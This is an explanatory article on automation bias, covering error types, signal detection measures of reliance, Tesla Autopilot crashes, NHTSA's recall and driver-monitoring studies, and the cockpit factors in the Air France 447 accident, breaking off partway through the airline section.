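# Reducing automation bias: measures aimed at users, system design and organizations, and how to choose between them

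## What automation bias is and where it can be reduced

Automation bias, also called over-reliance, is people's tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants, even when available evidence contradicts the system. Influential experiments in the 1990s studied airline pilots, and researchers have since reported the bias in hospitals, in air-defence units and among volunteers doing small tasks on a screen. It matters most where an organization relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes. A reviewer who accepts every output catches no mistakes, and because most outputs are right, it may be some time before anyone notices.

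*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines two kinds of error that the bias leads to. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, someone types "form" for "from" and sends the letter uncorrected because the spell-checker accepts "form" as a word. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a driver follows the satnav's instruction to turn left, past a "road closed" sign.

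Both people had the means to know better, and Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that automation bias requires this. Without the road sign, the driver's mistake would not count as automation bias. The contrary evidence must also be accessible in practice, meaning that someone with the expertise the job requires could recognize it with proper effort. They therefore exclude the analyst who has a few seconds per case and approves everything. They also exclude the judge who doubts a risk score but uses it anyway because that lowers his professional risk. These exclusions make sense for philosophers deciding whom to blame, but they are less useful for preventing errors, since the analyst and the judge also accept wrong outputs and would probably accept fewer under other conditions. The wider sense of automation bias (more reliance than the system's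 performance warrants, whatever the reason) includes both cases.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, where a person follows the machine without looking at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person follows it despite having looked. For the weak form, they cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown it was wrong. For the strong form, they cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced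 a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times.

An expert who is unsure of her own estimate may be reasonable to defer to a system that has usually been right. Even a sensible policy of deferring produces some bad switches, so the 38 observed do not show that deferring was unreasonable. A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also describe is better evidence of automation bias. Players first judged from a partner's record whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought it very likely that he would not, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. So some people do follow a machine against their own reading of the evidence, and a remedy that only makes checking easier would not help them, because they have already checked.

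### Complacency and under-reliance

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when automation does a job than when they do it by hand. Automation bias shows in the decision that follows, as an error of omission or commission. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency where several tasks compete for a person's attention. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, but researchers draw the boundary between them differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, which would limit automation bias to commission errors. Kahn and colleagues follow the broader usage, which includes both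 types of error.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in novices or in experts. This is a serious warning to anyone planning a course for users, but a measure that leaves much of the bias in place can still be worthwhile if it reduces errors.

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting or ignoring the system's output when it is right. Researchers used to call this disuse, and more recently have written about algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms human judgment. Almost anything that makes people warier of a machine can cause under-reliance, so counting commission errors is not enough to judge whether a measure has helped. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

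### Counting both errors

Judging whether people rely on AI appropriately requires both the share of wrong recommendations they accept and the share of right recommendations they reject. Researchers do not always report both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a measure of over-reliance and 8 a measure of under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which counts agreement with both right and wrong recommendations.

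A hypothetical example shows why the two rates are useful. A reviewer handles 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Whenever she rejects a wrong one, she reaches the right decision. She makes 11 errors by accepting 6 of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 5 of the right ones. Her employer then tries either a general warning that the system makes mistakes or a measure that helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

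| | Wrong ones accepted (of 10) | Right ones rejected (of 90) | Total errors | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 (60%) | 5 (5.6%) | 11 | 91% |
| After the warning | 4 (40%) | 12 (13.3%) | 16 | 82% |
| With better discrimination | 4 (40%) | 5 (5.6%) | 9 | 89% |

Both measures cut the commission errors from 6 to 4, so a study that counted only those would find them equally good. Yet the warning made her decisions worse overall, because it led her to reject seven more good recommendations while stopping only two more bad ones. Since right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, even a small rise in the rate at which she rejects right ones adds many errors. Accepting all 100 recommendations without reading them would produce 10 errors, one fewer than she made at first. The agreement rate is not a good measure of her decisions either, because a perfect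 reviewer would agree 90% of the time, and the first and third rows are equally close to that.

However, a person who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter approach that records the person's own answer first and then considers only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. It measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and how often they keep their own when the AI is wrong. Of the 22 experiments, 20 had people answer first. But answering first may itself change how people treat the advice.

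### Sensitivity and threshold

The warning and the better measure act on different quantities in signal detection theory, a model from the psychology of perception. In this model, every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of soundness. Right recommendations seem sounder than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are for her, and therefore how well she tells right from wrong. The threshold is how sound a recommendation must seem before she accepts it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this model for people who check AI outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They treat the error as the signal to detect, so their "response bias", which corresponds to the threshold here, is a readiness to report errors rather than to accept recommendations.

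The formulas are short. Let H be the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong ones that she accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. At first she has H = 85/90 and F = 6/10, which gives d′ ≈ 1.34 and c ≈ −0.92. After the warning, c rises to −0.43 while d′ barely changes, at 1.36, so she is harder to convince but no better at judging. If her discrimination improves instead, d′ rises to 1.85 and c changes less than it did after the warning, to −0.67.

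These comparisons treat all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are in practice. The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from the frequency of the signal, the sensitivity, and the benefit or harm of each outcome. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the reviewer at her original sensitivity would do best by being even laxer. She would then make about nine errors, accepting about eight of the ten wrong recommendations and rejecting only one right one. The warning becomes better than doing nothing if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three and a half times as much damage as rejecting a right one. Better discrimination is preferable to the warning at any ratio, because it prevents as many wrong acceptances and leads her to reject fewer right recommendations. Whether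 people rely too much on a system therefore depends partly on how much harm its mistakes do.

In some settings people accept too little advice from AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same model to ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person took its advice only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Putting those averages into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.4, which is poor, and a threshold on the sceptical side. This d′ is not comparable with the invented reviewer's, which includes the easy cases where person and machine agree. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, many participants would have gained from accepting more advice. In at least the deepfake and rearrest datasets, people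 answered before they saw the advice, and they may have defended answers they had already committed to. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people trust machines too much everywhere.

The threshold can also change without affecting total accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The signal here was the theme itself, so the threshold is how much evidence a person needed before saying the theme was present. Recommendations lowered that threshold, with no significant change in accuracy or sensitivity. The exploration tools did not change the threshold relative to working alone, but decisions took longer, averaging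 48.5 seconds against 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing present themes from absent ones, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which may be too harsh because the baseline was very cautious and the shift was towards the middle. Whether the shift does harm depends, again, on which kind of error is worse.

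### Three levels, and who can act on them

Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and threshold. Reviewers also have to act on the errors they detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity and the resources to stop or override the system. A reviewer who seems gullible may just lack the authority to override it.

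Kahn and colleagues group the causes of automation bias into three levels (users, system design and organizations) and treat each as a place to intervene. Their examples are Tesla's driver assistance, Airbus and Boeing flight decks, and two American air-defence systems. The table lists the factors they identify alongside typical measures.

| Level | Factors in Kahn and colleagues | Typical measures |
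|---|---|---|
| User | Knowledge, experience and familiarity with the technology; trust and confidence in oneself and in the system | Training, warnings, qualification standards |
| Technical design | Overall design, structure of the interface, feedback to the user | Confidence displays, attention monitoring, forced steps |
| Organization | Guidance documents, processes, procurement guidelines, audits, incentives, stated priorities, informal norms, training expectations | Staffing, procedures, authority to override, incentives, audits, legal duties |

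Kahn and colleagues leave task factors (time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress) out of scope. These can worsen or reduce the bias, and Kahn and colleagues ask designers, trainers and organizations to take them into account but do not examine them further. This gap is awkward for someone choosing a measure, because employers set many of these factors. For example, a manager who halves the number of cases per shift changes the conditions of use, which is an organizational measure. Scheduling cannot remove the stress of combat, but training and design can allow for it.

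Training is also hard to classify. Kahn and colleagues count it among the organizational factors, yet their remedy at the user level is a set of qualification standards, which organizations and governments may have to create. Each placement has a reason, since an organization provides the training and the user is changed by it. We can resolve this by classifying a measure by what it changes and asking separately who can introduce it. That may be the user, the developer (who builds the system), the deployer (who puts it to use) or a regulator. Training is then a user-level measure, because it changes what users know, and the deployer can usually introduce it or a regulator can require it.

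Measures at three levels can get a doctor to form her own diagnosis before she looks at the machine's. At the user level, she does so out of habit, perhaps after a course. This is the only version she can introduce alone. At the technical level, the software hides its output until she has typed an answer. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function, and it needs the developer, or a deployer with access to the settings. At the organizational level, the hospital writes the order of steps into its reading procedure. A habit can lapse at the end of a long shift and a written procedure depends on somebody enforcing it, whereas the software step comes up with every case, including those where it takes up her time without helping.

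## Tesla Autopilot: instructing drivers and monitoring their attention

A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver supervises. The levels are defined by SAE International, an engineering body, on a scale that runs from no automation to cars that need no driver. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organization, describes how the system and the driver divide the work. The system keeps the car centred in its lane at the speed the driver selected, slows for other vehicles and accelerates again when the way is clear. The driver has to watch the road closely and be ready to take over at any time.

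Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is the reviewer, and she accepts whatever the car does by doing nothing, since the car gives her no separate recommendations to approve. If the car neither brakes for an obstacle nor alerts her, and she doesn't brake either, she has made an omission error. Tesla has tried to prevent such errors by telling drivers to stay ready, which is a user-level measure, and by having the car check whether they are paying attention, which is a technical one.

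### The crashes behind the recall

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla's driver had been inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also criticized Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

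The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, can order recalls. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In 2021, it also began a broader investigation of Autopilot after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at accident scenes.

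NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It excludes 377 of them because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault or the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these 211 crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten in 19 of those. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

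One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one in 2016. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own monitoring criteria, which is good evidence that the monitoring failed to detect inattentive drivers. These cases don't show how often Autopilot causes crashes, because NHTSA had no reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

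Another 111 crashes followed mode confusion, where the driver is wrong about what the system is doing. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering it. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers and called it an outlier, because it combined weak checks on drivers with few limits on how they could use it. The agency concluded in *EA22002 Close Resume* that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that requires constant supervision. Tesla had already filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023.

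### What the update changed, and whether it was enough

The recall was a software update, which most of the cars received over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes.

| Problem | Change in the update |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancelled Autosteer by steering and did not notice | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With it on, steering by hand switches off the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
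| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements near traffic controls |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot started | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later in the drive | A one-week suspension for drivers whom the system had forcibly cut off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available |
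| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the old one, to find out whether these changes were adequate. It had counted 20 crashes among updated cars, including nine frontal collisions and five inadvertent overrides. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the opening document, records no injuries. Twenty crashes in about four months show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but judging whether crashes became rarer requires knowing how far the updated cars had travelled. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update.

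NHTSA's own tests are more damaging, because its engineers found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings started once they covered the cabin camera. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after introducing it. It had released other updates, aimed at skidding on wet roads and at collisions in turning lanes, without including them in the recall.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". The list of changes partly supports this view, since most adjust warnings or thresholds. The exception is the suspension, which takes Autopilot away from a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings.

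The inquiry still appears to be open. CBT News, reporting on another Tesla investigation that began in October 2025, listed Autopilot among the systems already under investigation. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) includes a timeline up to October 2026 that lists the inquiry's opening but no closing date. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, have received the update, but this figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

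Two more investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla product that also requires constant supervision. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and includes reports of cars driving through red lights. In March 2026 the agency escalated an inquiry into nine other crashes. WTOP News' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature as it prepares to sell* (2026) reports that the software in these crashes failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions. Drivers who have learned to wait for an alert are poorly prepared to take over when the system doesn't detect that its cameras' view is impaired.

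### How drivers learned the timing of the reminders

Unlike the crash investigations, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how the monitor affects ordinary driving. The researchers, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used recordings of 14 people, all new to partial automation, who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers first received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Cameras recorded their faces and hands, the display and the road ahead.

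At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through the driver's actions at the controls, mainly the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it silently showed a grey icon of two hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. The driver could dismiss this reminder by nudging the wheel or turning a scroll button on it. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and tones began. Finally, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

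Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Of these, 72 escalated past the silent first reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout. A single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, sometimes within two seconds.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated alerts per 1,000 miles fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and what would stop the alert. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week but only 43% in the fourth. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Around the first reminders, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points, and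 so did the share they spent looking away from both the road and the display.

Mueller and colleagues see this partly as good news, because escalating alerts evidently change drivers' behavior. Long lapses are probably riskier than short ones, so fewer escalations may mean less danger. But the drivers had more short lapses, and the study was far too small to measure crashes. The researchers also call the lockouts an effective deterrent, since there were nine in the first week and only one in the last. That is plausible for the one driver who had most of the lockouts, but the study had no comparison group without lockouts and can't establish the effect for drivers in general.

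The steering sensor both missed drivers' hands and mistook other body parts for them. In about half of the first reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers also stopped 126 alerts with a knee or another part of the body. The system gives drivers little reason to keep their hands on the wheel, because they still get reminders when their hands are resting there properly and can dismiss each reminder with a nudge after taking them off. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

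In a companion study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 drivers a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, also a Level 2 system, for four weeks each. The drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a phone when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The automation may not have caused all of the difference, since drivers chose when to switch it on and may have done so when they wanted a free hand.

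Two software updates during the Volvo study divided the drivers into three groups. The first two groups became more distracted with Pilot Assist in their second fortnight. The third drove after Volvo had added colours and escalating tones to the warnings, and was distracted from the start for more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on. It is unclear whether the stronger warnings helped, because the third group also differed in two other ways. Its drivers used highways more, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard about its limits. Learning about the limits may have delayed the distraction by a couple of weeks in the first two groups, but this effect can't be separated from the other differences, and any benefit wore off within the month.

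### Watching the road without acting

Since 2024, Tesla has mainly used its cabin camera to monitor drivers. The camera follows the driver's eyes, so it should be harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but some owners have reportedly fooled it with plastic doll heads. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's owner's manual warns that this monitoring won't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though they had not confirmed that the system was active.

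Better cameras could close many of these gaps, but experimental evidence suggests they would not prevent every crash by drivers who are already watching the road. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a Volvo test track for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had also tried explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

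The researchers attributed these crashes to expectation. After the car had handled everything for half an hour, some drivers saw the obstacle and assumed the car would handle that too. This resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, since the drivers had seen the obstacle. A gaze monitor would have correctly rated these drivers as attentive, because they were looking in the right place. Instruction had not solved the problem either. A driver can know that the system has limits and still not recognize when she has reached one, especially if she has never seen it fail.

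A test track may exaggerate the effect. Participants could reasonably assume that the researchers would keep them safe, and not every driver would brake for a garbage bag. Most of the drivers avoided a crash. Still, the experiment is a reason to interpret NHTSA's braking data cautiously. The agency took late braking as a sign that drivers were not engaged, but a driver who was watching and waiting for the car to brake would also brake late.

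Monitoring attention therefore relies on indirect signs. Turning force on the steering wheel is taken as a sign that the driver's hands are on it, hands on the wheel as a sign that her eyes are on the road, and eyes on the road as a sign that she is ready to act. Autopilot's original sensor measured only turning force, and drivers learned to apply it without the behavior it was meant to indicate. A camera measures attention more directly and would catch a driver reading her phone, but it can't tell whether she is prepared to brake. An expert quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* described a driver with her eyes on the road who is "a million miles away" in her head.

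### Letting drivers share the steering

Another approach is to let drivers take part in the steering. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer and then switched Autosteer off, which can discourage them from steering. The other systems it tested suspended their lane-centring while the driver steered and resumed it afterwards, a feature designers call cooperative steering.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop steering. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said whether they would steer and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. When passing a pickup that was towing a trailer and weaving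 in and out of the next lane, Ford and Nissan owners were 48% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to answer that they would leave the wheel untouched. The difference was 40% for a pickup that drove steadily but close to the line.

These figures show what owners said they would do, and nobody observed their driving. Ford buyers may also differ from Tesla buyers in ways unrelated to steering. However, each group included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't, so that difference is unlikely to explain the result. Most owners believed that their system was cooperative, whether or not it was, so if the design does affect them, it probably does so through habit. A driver who has to reactivate the system every time she steers may learn not to touch the wheel.

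This creates a difficulty for one part of the recall, the new single-pull setting, in which steering by hand switches off the cruise control along with Autosteer. The driver is then clearly in charge again, which should reduce mode confusion, but each steering correction becomes more of a nuisance. Suspending and resuming lane-centring, as other manufacturers do, could reduce both problems, and NHTSA's comparison shows this was technically possible.

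### Names, marketing and Tesla's defence

The Washington Times (2024) quoted NHTSA documents that described "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA thought the name might contribute to this gap. Other manufacturers use words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver and the system work together, whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. A name affects what users believe about a system before they read any instructions, and only the developer can change it unless a regulator or court intervenes.

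Authorities in California and Germany have objected to how Tesla names or markets its driver-assistance features. A law California passed in 2022 effectively bans Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars there for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026 because Tesla had stopped using the term in its Californian marketing. By then Tesla had also added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. The German transport ministry called that name misleading, and Tesla then offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe instead, Digital Trends reports.

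In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, leaving the company liable for about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. It isn't clear from the percentage how much jurors blamed the name "Autopilot" rather than the system's design. There is little evidence that the name caused crashes. NHTSA wrote only that it "may lead" drivers to trust the system too much, and nobody has compared crashes among drivers of the same car under two different names. But changing a name costs little, so a regulator doesn't need strong evidence to ask for it.

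According to Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla has answered such criticism by arguing to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This is a serious argument about who is to blame, and the Florida jury evidently gave it some weight, since it assigned Tesla only a third of the responsibility. But instructing drivers is less convincing as a way to prevent crashes. The drivers in the MIT and IIHS study had an hour and a half of personal training, far more than most buyers get, and they still took their hands off the wheel more often as the month went on. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training helped, but much of the problem plainly remained.

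Tesla has also undercut its own message. In December 2025 someone asked Elon Musk, its chief executive, whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving. He replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic, although texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state.

### Safeguards that drivers can switch off

The recall addressed mode confusion with a single-pull setting, which was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it back while the car was moving. A driver who cancels Autosteer without noticing has little reason to look for a setting that would prevent it. The owners who turn it on are likely to be careful ones who read about updates, and they probably need it least.

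One argument for letting drivers choose is that some will find the setting irritating, and people who dislike a safeguard may look for ways around it, as the doll heads suggest. A compromise would be to turn the setting on by default, since most people keep defaults, and let drivers who object switch it off only while parked.

A driver can't decline the lockout, however. The driver who accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts most obviously needed such a feature but would hardly have volunteered for it. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of the cars with the single-pull setting on and off, which would show how many of the two million updated cars were using this part of the remedy.

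## Airline flight decks: design philosophies, two kinds of accident and simulator experiments

Unlike Tesla owners who use driver assistance, airline pilots have to qualify on the aircraft they fly and return to the simulator regularly, so they are a good test of whether expertise protects people from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that expertise doesn't protect people if the interface is poor. They cite the loss of an Airbus in 2009 and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and connect these accidents with how each manufacturer divides authority between pilot and computer.

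### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus builds hard limits into its aircraft. When the pilot moves the sidestick, computers translate the movement into positions of the control surfaces, but they won't carry out a command that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes in which it can fly safely. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, describes how the computers on the Airbus A330 limit pitch, bank, the load the pilot can put on the structure, and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Beyond a certain angle of attack, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. While the limits are working, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft.

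Boeing uses soft limits. They warn the pilot near the edge of the flight envelope, but the pilot can override them and fly beyond it.

The manufacturers guard against different errors. Hard limits protect against a pilot who makes a dangerous input, perhaps in a panic, but only if the computers have correct data. Soft limits let the pilot override the computer when it is wrong or its designers didn't foresee the situation, but the pilot has to recognize the problem in time.

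The contrast is less sharp in the manufacturers' own principles, which Kahn and colleagues reproduce from a 2001 handbook chapter by Kathy Abbott. One Airbus rule is that automation must not work against the pilot within the normal flight envelope unless this is absolutely necessary for safety. Under Boeing's principles, the pilot is the final authority, but systems should also tolerate errors.

Both manufacturers have good safety records, which shows that an airline can operate safely with either design philosophy. Kahn and colleagues take the records as proof that both approaches are effective when applied consistently. But it isn't clear from the records how much of the safety comes from the design philosophy, since the two manufacturers also share regulators, airports and training methods, and Kahn and colleagues don't compare accident rates.

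### Air France 447: a correct warning that nobody acted on

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. The copilot at the controls had about 2,900 flying hours, and the copilot monitoring him had about 6,500.

Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes whose pressure readings the aircraft uses to calculate its airspeed. The speed measurements no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a backup mode without the hard limit on angle of attack. The pilots therefore had to fly by hand just as the aircraft lost its protection against stalling.

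The flying pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. A stall warning sounded briefly. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the aircraft kept losing speed.

The stall warning came on again 46 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the flying pilot applied full thrust and raised it. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The original fault lasted no more than about a minute, but when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

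The BEA couldn't establish what the pilots were thinking, but it found several features of the cockpit that made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected a sudden drop in several speed measurements, but the failure display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The messages also replaced one another quickly. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

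The stall warning consisted of a synthetic voice and a noise like a cricket. It had no specific visual sign, because the marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared along with the speed data. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The BEA cites research suggesting that people under a heavy workload tend to favour what they see and can miss a rare alarm.

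The warning was also misleading later on. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. To someone who didn't know about the 60-knot rule, raising the nose would have seemed to help.

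The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that shows the pilot where to point the nose, may also have encouraged him to climb. The crossbars disappeared when the speed readings failed and reappeared by themselves several times. Just before the long stall warning, they came back in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, so they indicated nose-up when the correct response to the warning was to lower the nose. The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow them. If he did, this was a commission error and the clearest instance of automation bias in the accident. But the flight recorder didn't store the crossbars' position, and the BEA says elsewhere that it isn't certain the crew followed them.

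The BEA looked at seventeen similar losses of airspeed data to test a simpler explanation, that this crew was less experienced or more nervous than usual. The crews in those cases had rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had noticed the stall warning, but many had thought it inconsistent with the rest of the situation. They had some reason to doubt it, because in cruise the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that sets off the warning. In alternate law, moderate turbulence can therefore trigger it briefly without putting the aircraft in danger. A crew that has just heard two short warnings of this kind is likely to doubt the next one, even if it is genuine.

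Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared the response. Pilots learn the correct movement in such a session, but not how to recognize an unexpected stall. The BEA also thinks that the flying pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which had been true on nearly every flight he had made in it until the hard limits were gone.

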